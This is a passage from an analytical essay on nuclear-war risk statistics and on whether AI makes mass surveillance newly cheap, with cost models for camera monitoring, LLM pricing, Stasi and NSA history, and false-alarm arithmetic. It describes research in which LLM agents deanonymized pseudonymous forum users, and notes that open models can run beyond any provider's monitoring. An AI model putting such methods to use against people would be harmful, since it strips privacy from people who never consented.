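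The case for deterrence is strongest for the two superpowers. Culp cited work by Christoph Bluth, who argued that fear of nuclear retaliation led Soviet leaders to drop Lenin's doctrine that war with the capitalist powers was inevitable. But deterrence does not prevent all fighting between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union and China clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 2025, though both conflicts stopped far short of all-out war.

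Deterrence is a poor explanation of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had none, or why the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (2007) argued that a norm had made using them unthinkable for a decent country. There is good evidence that American officials felt this norm early. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained in 1953 about a "taboo" on the weapons and wanted to get rid of it. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one would use a bullet, but by 1964 President Johnson was saying that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

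The norm against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, at least among the public. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. Officials may also have had practical reasons to hold back, whether or not they felt bound by the norm. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would do American forces little good in Vietnam.

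Scarcity explains why no terrorist group or private army has used a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, expensive plants to make, and treaties and inspections make them harder to get. Eight states have followed the United States in building the bomb, and many more could. But scarcity cannot explain why a government that already has hundreds of warheads holds back from using them.

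That leaves luck, and the evidence for luck comes from close calls:

- **October 27, 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account the captain wanted the torpedo made ready, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him down.
- **November 9, 1979.** Someone ran a training program on live American warning computers, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing.
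- **September 26, 1983.** Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

People draw opposite lessons from these incidents because in each one a warning system or chain of command went wrong, and a person or a second sensor caught the mistake. Mueller took the reassuring side in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, writing that either "we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." We may also have been moderately lucky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there had been ten serious alarms in eighty years, each with a 5% chance of ending in a launch. The chance of getting through all ten would be about 60%, so survival would not require extraordinary luck, but it would not prove that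 we had been safe either.

### Whether war is in decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has fallen over the centuries and that the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful for the great powers. He measured deaths as a share of population. About 244,600 people died in organized violence in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), a summary from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard count. That is about 3 in every 100,000 people. In an average year, the Second World War killed more than a hundred times that share of the world's population, although its total includes deaths from famine and disease, which Uppsala leaves out.

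In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied about two thousand years of wars and found no trend in the time between the largest ones. War deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of the dead, so an average taken over a period without such a war is far too low. Europe had no war on the scale of Napoleon's between 1815 and 1914, a longer gap than the one since 1945. Aaron Clauset (2018) calculated that the present peace among states would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance.

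Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) found that the rate at which countries used force against each other, relative to their opportunities to do so, rose until the end of the Cold War and fell only afterward. It found no sign that wars have become less likely to grow very large once they start. Pinker has said that he was describing the past and never promised that the decline in violence would continue. That is fair, but it means that his figures cannot be used to estimate how likely a huge war is.

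Recent years do not support the optimistic case. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people. Deaths from one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians, rose more than fivefold to about 76,500, mostly because a paramilitary force carried out massacres after capturing the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which also uses Uppsala data, put the year's total at more than 255,000 deaths. That makes 2025 one of the deadliest years since the Cold War, though no one used a nuclear weapon.

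### What eighty years can prove

If the chance of a nuclear attack were the same every year, call it *p*, the chance of eighty years without one would be

**(1 − p)⁸⁰**

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without an attack | Chance of at least one in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Eight decades without a nuclear attack are strong evidence against high risks. If Snow's certainty meant a 90% chance of an attack in each decade, the odds against this record would have been a hundred million to one. But the record is only weak evidence for an annual risk of 0.5% over one of 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favor the lower one by only three to two, and at either level an attack within a lifetime is a serious possibility.

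The risk of nuclear war varied from year to year and was probably much higher in October 1962 than in 1995, but survival depends on the total risk over the whole period. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. A single crisis with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war carries as much risk as eighty years at 0.5% a year. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, but those two weeks could still account for most of the risk of the whole Cold War, and a later crisis could be as dangerous.

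Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war also means a large number of expected deaths. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an invented but not extreme figure, a yearly risk of 0.5% means an average of 500,000 deaths a year, about twice Uppsala's count for all organized violence in 2025. A 1% risk means an average of a million. There would be no deaths from nuclear war in 199 years out of 200 at the lower risk, or in 99 out of 100 at the higher.

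## The view that AI makes surveillance a new danger

The view that new technology changes the scale of abuse is better supported by numbers for surveillance than for nuclear war, because police and intelligence agencies pay for surveillance every day. Surveillance used to require people to follow a suspect, make sense of the notes and recordings, and connect them with records in other offices. GPS devices and mobile phones removed most of the work of following people before chatbots were available. People who see a new danger argue that AI is now removing the rest of the labor, along with the need to find officials willing to do it.

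### The cost of following a car

Bankston and Soltani estimated what it would cost federal agents to track one car for 28 days, the period in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which the police had put a GPS device on a suspect's car. Following a car covertly through a city takes five cars, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one to move ahead. With an agent in each at $50 an hour, plus running costs, this costs $275 an hour. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and the subscription costs $40 a month. Phone companies also sold location data to the police, at very different prices.

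| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car with a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Phone tracking through T-Mobile | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone tracking through AT&T | $800 | $1.19 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

The beeper, a transmitter that police used in the 1970s and 1980s, cut the cost of following a suspect by a little more than half, because two agents still had to drive within a few miles of it. GPS cut the cost by a factor of 770 because no agent has to be nearby. It also removed the financial reason to stop, since nearly all the expense comes at the start. One day of GPS tracking costs $10 an hour, while four weeks cost $0.36 an hour. Each extra day of following a suspect used to require a new decision to continue, as a massacre by hand does, but a device already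 on the car keeps reporting until someone decides to remove it.

Justice Samuel Alito based his opinion in *Jones* on this point. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Tracking someone for a long time took a large team, so the police saved it for important cases. That protection can disappear without any change in the law. Richard Posner, an appeals judge, had made a similar point a few years earlier, when he compared mass tracking to hiring another 10 million police officers to tail every vehicle in the country. Bankston and Soltani wanted the courts to step in when a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one.

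The table leaves out equipment, because agencies spread its cost over many cases. It also leaves out the time agents spend reviewing the data and acting on it, which matters more. An agent in a car sees whom the suspect meets, while a GPS device produces a long list of coordinates that somebody has to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer needs two hours to review four weeks of coordinates. That would add $100 to a $240 bill, which is manageable for one suspect. Doing it for all of America's roughly 280 million vehicles would take about 3.5 million officers with no other duties, several times as many as the country has. The phone prices also date from 2009. The table is good evidence that collecting locations, though not interpreting them, had become cheap by 2014.

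### Surveillance and spying

Schneier explained what AI changes by comparing two reports a private detective might hand in. Surveillance would produce a list of where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while spying, with a bug in your home or a tap on your phone, would produce a record of what you said.

Computers made it easy long ago to track people's movements and purchases, because a database can sort these records without understanding them. Saved records also let an agency search past activity without starting from a suspect. It could list every red sedan that used a road last month, or look for pairs of phones that approach each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later as they move apart, which may be a sign of a secret meeting. Conversations were harder to monitor, because someone had to listen to each tapped phone. Chinese censors could block posts that contained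 certain words, but people easily got around the filters.

Language models can summarize a conversation and sort millions of others by topic, for far less than it would cost to pay people to do it. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text, image or sound. Google Cloud counts 25 tokens for each second of audio, or 90,000 for an hour, and its small models cost 30 to 50 cents per million tokens. Processing an hour of talk therefore costs three to five cents, whereas an hour of an FBI agent's time costs $50, over a thousand times as much. Text is cheaper still. A million e-mails of 300 words each contain about 400 million tokens, which cost $120 to process at 30 cents per million.

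At those prices an agency could afford to have a model listen to every American. If it had recordings of one hour of each person's speech a day, an amount chosen for illustration, processing a year of them would cost about $3 billion to $6 billion. But nobody records most of what people say, so the low price matters most for communications that somebody already stores, such as e-mails, messages and intercepted calls.

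Schneier conceded that the models miss important things and get others wrong, but said that people do too. He also expected people who know they are being watched to censor themselves. In his 2023 essay he wrote that the era of mass spying was about to begin, and *AI and Spying* (2026), his law-journal version of the argument, repeats that sentence. The claim is still a forecast about what governments and companies will do with a capacity they now have.

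### Watching every camera in America

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known estimate of this capacity in March 2026. No agency has enough people to watch every security camera in the United States, so he worked out what an AI model would charge to do it. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of ten cents per million tokens. There are 8,640 ten-second intervals in a day, so the yearly cost is

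**8,640 × 365 × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $315 per camera**

For 100 million cameras, that comes to $31.5 billion, which Patel rounded to $30 billion. The US government spends a little over $100 billion a year on intelligence, so the sum is large but affordable. Human guards could not do the job at any price, because even if each watched ten screens at once, covering all the cameras day and night would take about 44 million full-time workers, roughly a quarter of the American workforce.

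The number of cameras is plausible. CBS News reported that the research firm IHS Markit counted 70 million in 2018 and expected 85 million by 2021. The frame rate is low. One frame every ten seconds is enough to record who is sitting in a waiting room, but a car at 30 miles an hour covers 440 feet in that time and could pass a camera without appearing in any frame. Google's standard rate for video is one frame per second, at 258 tokens per frame. Google counts 1,290 tokens for a sharper image, so Patel's figure of 1,000 tokens is fair for a frame with some detail.

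His price is also still realistic. Google still sells one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at exactly ten cents per million input tokens, and charges half as much for jobs that can wait. Its newer small models cost 25 and 30 cents. DeepInfra's *Gemma 4 Pricing, Benchmarks & Real-World Cost Analysis* (2026) lists a price of seven cents for Gemma 4, a Google model that accepts images and that anyone can download and run. But Patel counted only the input, and written output costs more per token than images do. Adding a 50-token note (fewer than 40 words) to every frame would add about $6 billion at Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's output price of 40 cents per million tokens.

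Each row of this table changes one part of the estimate, except the last, which changes two:

| Change | Cost per year for 100 million cameras |
|---|---|
| None (Patel's figures) | $31.5 billion |
| A 50-token note on every frame | $37.8 billion |
| Half price for jobs that can wait | $15.8 billion |
| Gemma 4, at $0.07 per million tokens | $22.1 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.30 | $94.6 billion |
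| Rough frames of 258 tokens | $8.1 billion |
| Rough frames of 258 tokens, one per second | $81.4 billion |

Patel's total therefore seems right to within a factor of about four. Software that skips frames without movement could make any of these figures much smaller, since most cameras film empty rooms at night.

### Whether the price will keep falling

The weakest part of the estimate is its projection of future costs, which relies on Patel's claim that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the cost would fall to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and by 2030 watching the whole country might cost less than remodeling the White House.

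The price of some AI abilities does fall tenfold a year or faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of matching a given test score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, but doubted that the fastest falls would last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included the number of tokens each model uses, because newer models often generate long reasoning before they answer. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best value. On a test of hard science questions, it fell 31-fold for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

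A cheap model can describe a camera frame, so the slower rates may be the right ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices in the cheapest tier halved about every 1.1 years, a little less than a twofold fall each year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) also calculated a fall of about twofold a year, from OpenAI's input prices between 2020 and 2026. These rates don't fit the camera problem exactly. The cheap models in Du's data were improving as their prices fell, so the price of one fixed task must have fallen faster than the price of a token. The 1.7-fold rate comes from science questions rather than pictures.

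Starting from $31.5 billion in March 2026, the bill would reach $300 million in spring 2028 if prices fell tenfold a year, in early 2029 if they fell fivefold, in 2033 at Du's rate, and around the end of 2034 if they fell 1.7-fold. Prices could also stop falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips, which run many AI models, as demand for AI surged in 2026. The lowest price for Google's smallest models also rose, from 7.5 cents per million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 30 cents for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although the newer model is better.

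A slower fall in prices weakens Patel's timetable more than his argument, because a government does not need to process footage from every camera in the country. Ten million cameras would be more than enough to cover the streets, stations and public buildings of every large city, and at his original prices, processing their footage would cost about $3 billion a year.

### Access, storage and follow-up

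Patel's estimate covers only the cost of running the model. The government does not own most of the cameras, and CBS noted that businesses do much of the surveillance in the United States. Many shops store their footage on a local recorder and overwrite it after a few weeks. An agency would have to connect these systems to a network and either pay the owners or force them to cooperate. This could easily cost more than running the model, and it would be hard to do in secret.

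Storage would be cheap if the agency kept only the notes. At 200 characters a frame, a year of notes from all the cameras comes to about 63 million gigabytes. If storage costs two cents a gigabyte each month, keeping the notes would cost about $15 million a year. Keeping the pictures as well, at 100 kilobytes each, would cost about $7.6 billion a year.

People would still have to check the model's alarms. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, and if the model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would raise 864,000 a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 18,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, at a cost of $2.6 billion a year at the FBI agent's rate. Both the error rate and the ten minutes are invented. An agency would need these checks to arrest people the same day, but it could skip nearly all of them if it only wanted a record to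 search later, once it had taken an interest in someone.

The notes also lack names. A model can record that a man in a red jacket entered a pharmacy at 4:10, but an investigator still has to identify him from his face, license plate, phone or bank card.

### Joining the records

Amodei's objection to domestic mass surveillance concerned this last step, because AI could combine, "automatically and at massive scale", records that the government can already buy. The statement acknowledged that members of both parties in Congress had opposed such purchases and that the intelligence agencies had admitted they raise privacy concerns. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance was already illegal, but Amodei's argument was about records that officials can legally buy. Limiting what officials may collect does little if the harm comes from combining records they already have.

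Joining records works because a few ordinary facts are enough to single out most people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, birth date and sex uniquely identified 87% of Americans. There were roughly 30,000 residential ZIP codes, some 29,000 possible birth dates for people up to the age of eighty, and two sexes. That makes about 1.75 billion combinations for a population of 250 million, so most people had a combination that no one else shared. Philippe Golle later repeated the calculation with newer census data and got 63%.

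Matching of this kind needs tidy tables, which online posts don't provide. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from ordinary posts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked AI agents with web search to work out who each person was. The agents named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search took minutes and cost between $1 and $4. An investigator paid $50 an hour might need several hours to do the same work from the same clues. The researchers thought the models' main advantage was their low cost.

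In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They set the method to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its matches to be correct, and it still found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical technique, adapted from one that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public movie reviews, found 0.1%. The success rate falls only gradually as the number of candidates grows. When the researchers accepted 90% accuracy, the share of accounts found fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. They projected 27% for 100 million.

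People who write little about themselves are much harder to identify. In a test on Reddit, the researchers split each user's posts about movies into two profiles and tried to match them. At 99% accuracy, they matched only 2.8% of the pairs. At 90% accuracy, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned just one movie in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that their test cases were probably easier than average, since someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page cannot care much about staying anonymous. They also ran one test on people whose identities really had been hidden, using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agents identified 9 of 33 scientists, by the researchers' own judgment, and got two wrong. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, though the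 interview result does not reflect well on the company.

The 99% figure would be lower in a search of the whole population, because in the main tests everyone had a match to find. Suppose an agency ran the LinkedIn method on 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 had an account on the forum, and the method named a wrong account as often as it did in the test, for about one person in 220. It would identify about 450 accounts correctly and about 450 wrongly, so half its answers would be false. A careful investigator could treat the answers as leads and check them, but an official who acted on all of them would punish hundreds of people for things that strangers wrote.

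The researchers concluded that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms, which extends Alito's argument about GPS to text. Their evidence supports this for people who post a lot about their work and lives. It shows a smaller loss of privacy for careful people who say little, though that loss may grow as the models improve.

### Officials who might refuse

A government that replaces people with software gains obedience as well as cheap labor. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, gave the example of a tax agency staffed by AI in his Windows on Theory blog post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The agency's leaders could order investigations of their political enemies on a large scale, and no inspector would leak the order or disobey it. Even a well-behaved AI inspector might not realize what was going on, because it may see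 only one taxpayer's file. A human inspector who reads the news would notice that everyone on the list belongs to the opposition.

John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, tried something close to this with human staff in 1972. He gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a long list of Democrats to investigate. The plan needed the cooperation of people who could see what it was for. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it, and Walters locked it in his safe.

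Patel gave two other examples of people who prevented a disaster by refusing orders, and neither is quite right. He said that the Berlin Wall fell because border guards refused to shoot. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte, in *The Collapse*, describes guards who had no clear orders on the night of November 9, 1989, after a party official mistakenly announced that East Germans could leave at once. Harald Jäger, a senior officer at one crossing, kept telephoning his superiors, got no useful answer and finally opened the gate because the crowd had grown too large to hold back. Patel's other example was Stanislav Petrov, who supposedly refused to alert his superiors to the false alarm of 1983 but did report it to them.

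In both cases a person on the spot used judgment when the orders or the instruments made no sense. That still limits abuse, but it differs from conscientious refusal, which is rarer than Patel's argument suggests. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* describes a German police battalion whose commander offered to excuse any man who felt unable to take part in the massacre of Jews at Józefów in 1942. Only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once, though more dropped out after the shooting began. Well over 100,000 people took part in the genocide in Rwanda.

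A police state has to recruit, pay and watch its human staff, and these burdens limit it more reliably than the staff's consciences do. Barak's figure that one East German in a hundred informed for the Stasi, the secret police, agrees with historians' counts. He also mentioned purges of the KGB to ensure loyalty, but the worst purges of the Soviet secret police were those of the KGB's forerunner, the NKVD, in the late 1930s. Stalin had two of its chiefs shot. A dictator who needs a large secret police force has reason to fear it. Replacing it with software would remove that reason unless someone else took control of the software.

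A large staff also makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret program needs 1,000 analysts, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it each year. The chance of a year without a leak is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If ten engineers run AI analysts instead, it is about 95%. Real employees are evidently much more discreet than this. Many people at the National Security Agency knew that it was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the program ran for years before one contractor, Edward Snowden, gave the documents to journalists in 2013. But a program with very few employees might never have had anyone willing to leak it.

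AI companies could take over part of the job of refusing, as Anthropic tried to do when it turned down the Pentagon's terms. Barak hoped they could also build monitoring into their systems. He pointed out that it would not have to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests that some are bound to be noticed. This could work for a model that runs on a company's own servers. But Patel expected governments to turn to open models once those were good enough, and Gemma 4 can already describe a camera frame for a few thousandths of a cent. A government can download it and run it on its own computers without asking Google's permission or letting anyone monitor its use.

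## The view that AI surveillance continues an old practice

People who think AI surveillance continues an old practice can accept every price cited as evidence of a new danger. They argue that governments watched whole populations long before the price fell, and that a machine able to watch everyone may do it badly. They also point out that the law already forbids the worst uses. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

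### The Stasi's staff and files

East Germany is the standard example of a state that relied on staff and informants to watch its people. When the Stasi collapsed, it had 91,015 full-time employees and 173,000 informants, according to Gary Bruce in the essay collection *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014). Together they made up roughly one adult in fifty. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the number of informants at 189,000, DW reported in *Citizen Spies* (2008). The Gestapo had about 7,000 staff before the war, for a population more than three times as large as East Germany's.

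The Stasi showed that a government can keep records on a large part of its population without AI. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, describes a central card index on six million people, about a million of them West Germans. East Germany had 16.4 million inhabitants. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* lists 111 kilometers of documents, including 12 kilometers of file cards.

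The Stasi watched most people less closely than its staff and files suggest. Bruce estimates that about 40% of the informants did not spy in the usual sense. Some lent their homes for secret meetings, and others held official posts and reported on the general mood. Jens Gieseke, writing in the same book, thinks the phrase "total penetration" is misleading. From 1961 on, 70 to 80% of the Stasi's arrest cases involved people who had tried to leave the country. The Stasi crushed strikes and collective petitions, but by the later decades a worker could usually grumble about prices or tell a political joke without being punished.

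The Stasi also gathered far more information than it acted on. In 1987 its military department had 22,585 informants, about one for every 13 soldiers and civilian employees it was responsible for, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files. The next year the department ran 59 full operations and 312 checks on individuals.

Part of the reason was probably labor, which is a good argument for the scale-change view. Perleberg, a rural district of some 90,000 people, had 53 Stasi employees in 1989, and fewer than half of them did any surveillance. The officers met informants about seven times a day and received more than 5,000 written reports in a typical year. Somebody had to read each one, compare it with the files and decide whether it mattered. A language model priced at 30 cents per million tokens could now read a year of these reports for about a dollar, if they averaged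 500 words.

An AI model could not have recruited the Stasi's informants. Officers spent much of their time finding potential informants, looking for leverage over them, and keeping them talking. One teacher asked to stop informing because spying conflicted with his Christian faith, but he continued after his officer asked whether he liked his teaching job. But phones and payment systems now supply much of what the Stasi needed informants to find out, such as where people went and whom they met.

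The cost of carrying out mass surveillance by hand would stop most governments. By Jedlitschka's figures, the Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. At the Stasi's ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police. At the FBI's rate of $50 an hour, they would cost some $190 billion a year, nearly double what the country spends on intelligence. A government can keep a large part of its people under watch without AI if it will pay almost any price, but few have done so, which is partly why East Germany is famous.

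### Informants in China

China is a harder case for the view that technology has changed surveillance, because it has the technology and still relies heavily on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei collected data from the yearbooks that Chinese counties publish and concluded in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the system depends on party organization and labor. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimated that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, most of them unpaid. The share in East Germany was about the same.

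China's secret police are much smaller, relative to population, than the Stasi was. In an interview that The Diplomat published as *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei put the main domestic security agency at about 100,000 agents. With as many agents per person as the Stasi had, China would have more than eight million. He attributes most of the difference to organization. Party committees at every level of government direct the work and hand much of it to universities, neighborhood committees and state-owned companies. Pei said a foreign government can buy the cameras, but "they cannot import the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

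Surveillance needs human labor because cameras and phone tracking miss a lot. People can wear masks or leave their phones at home. Local officials and informants still check where people on official watch lists are, and around politically sensitive dates the authorities may assign five people to watch one target. The two main lists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Assigning five watchers to everyone on them would take about 37 to 64 million people.

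Pei thinks the system could become overwhelmed if an economic slump turned another 1% of the population into targets. This is the best evidence in his work for the opposing view, because cheaper software might lift a limit that comes from labor. If a model can follow that additional 1% through phone records, messages and camera footage, the government needs informants only for the people the model loses track of.

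His sources also reveal more about labor than about technology. Counties boast in their yearbooks about how many informants they recruited, but how the high-tech system works is secret, and Pei said outsiders know little about it beyond the hardware that local governments buy. His research also mostly describes China before language models became cheap. It is good evidence that cameras and databases did not replace informants, but weaker evidence about what a government could do with language models. Pei thought that combining informants with technology made the system more effective.

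### Collecting everyone's phone records

American intelligence agencies were collecting records on nearly everyone, without language models, two decades before the Anthropic dispute. Soon after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk on the president's authority. From 2006, the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Snowden's leak revealed the program in June 2013.

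David Medine described the NSA's phone records program to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that had investigated the program. Phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their records every day. The records showed the numbers, date and length of each call, but not what anyone said. An analyst could search them only by starting from a number, called a seed, after one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was connected to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group.

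Three steps go a long way. If each phone had 75 contacts and none of them overlapped, one seed would lead to

**75 + 75² + 75³ ≈ 428,000 numbers**

People's contacts overlap a great deal, so the true figure would be lower. But suspicion of one person could still expose the calling records of an enormous number of people who had never spoken to the suspect.

In January 2014 the board reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records*, 2014). The program had helped to identify one terrorist in seven years, and the board thought the police would have found him anyway (Perez, 2014). Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

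Defenders of the continuity view can conclude from this that bulk collection does not need modern AI, and that a government that collects everything may learn very little from it. The second conclusion applies to this program more than to surveillance in general. Later in 2014 the same board judged that another NSA program, which collects the communications of selected foreigners abroad, was valuable.

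The low yield is also a reason for concern, because the program ran for more than a decade anyway. A police chief who assigned a detective to every telephone in the country would have to show results to keep the funding. Officials could keep the phone program going because computers did nearly all the work, and it ended only after a leak, a public argument and an act of Congress in 2015. The NSA's analysts also could not read everything, so they started from a suspicious number and left most of the records unexamined. Language models relax that limit on how much can be read.

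### Too many false alarms

Searching everyone for a few dangerous people produces so many errors that the watchers may drown in them. Schneier, now the best-known advocate of the view that AI brings mass spying, made this argument himself in a 2006 *Wired* essay, *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 terrorists, and that software scans everyone, catches 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These are invented numbers, and generous ones. The software finds 2,970 of the 3,000, but it also flags about 300,000 innocent people. The share of flagged people who are terrorists is

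**2,970 / (2,970 + 299,997) ≈ 1%**

An officer who investigated everyone on the list would clear about a hundred people for each terrorist. If the country had only 30 terrorists, the officer would clear about ten thousand people for each one. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because nearly all the errors come from the enormous number of innocent people.

A list of 303,000 names is still much shorter than one of 300 million. If an officer spent ten hours on each name (also an invented figure), one sweep would occupy about 1,500 officers for a year, a number a large country could employ. A new sweep every month that flagged different people each time would need about 18,000 officers, more than the FBI has special agents. When humans do the investigating, the argument is therefore strong against constant searches but weaker against occasional ones.

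AI makes the follow-up cheap too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the intelligence agencies could have the equivalent of millions or tens of millions of analysts instead of thousands. In the tests that matched anonymous forum accounts to real people, each AI search cost between $1 and $4. At $4, investigating all 303,000 people would cost about $1.2 million. Suppose that each round of follow-up keeps 90% of the real terrorists and clears 99% of the innocent people:

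| | Terrorists left | Innocent people left | Share who are terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 3,000 | 299,997,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first scan | 2,970 | 300,000 | 1% |
| After one AI follow-up | 2,673 | 3,000 | 47% |
| After two AI follow-ups | 2,406 | 30 | 99% |

The last two rows assume that the errors in each round are independent of those in earlier rounds. If the follow-up uses a similar model on the same records, it will probably repeat many of the original scan's errors, and the list will shrink much less. For example, a man whose cousin shares a phone with a suspect will look suspicious in every round. Further rounds help only if they add new evidence, and sometimes there is none. So AI weakens the objection considerably but doesn't remove it, and the size of the effect depends on data that no agency publishes.

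False alarms also matter less to a government that is looking for something common, so they give people almost no protection from a search for dissent. If the software looked for 30 million people who had criticized the president in private messages, instead of 3,000 terrorists, and had the same error rates, it would flag 29.7 million critics and 270,000 people who had never criticized him. About 99% of the list would be correct.

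A government that wants to frighten people may not care much about accuracy. Jedlitschka argued that the East German state depended on the "myth" of an all-seeing secret police, so people obeyed partly because they did not know what it knew. Even a false accusation could lead to a long investigation. In 1950s Gransee, another rural district, a 70-year-old man told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy, and it investigated for a year before concluding that he was taking revenge on her for refusing to sleep with him. The investigation found no spy, but people who heard about it could still have concluded that they should be careful.

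However, Gieseke quotes research suggesting that many East Germans, especially in the working class, never felt touched by the Stasi. Fear probably depends on people seeing someone suffer for what the watchers found, so an agency that only collects records in secret may frighten nobody. Researchers have also tried to measure whether cheaper surveillance has led to more repression.

### "All lawful uses"

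The US Department of War made the continuity argument most directly in 2026, when it told Anthropic that existing law already dealt with mass surveillance. According to Ball, the Department first agreed to use Claude, Anthropic's model, on classified work in the summer of 2024, on terms that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It kept both restrictions when it expanded the contract to as much as $200 million in 2025. That fall its technology chief, Emil Michael, reviewed the terms and decided that the Department could not accept them.

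In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Officials warned that they might otherwise label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use its products more widely. Amodei refused on February 26 and called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

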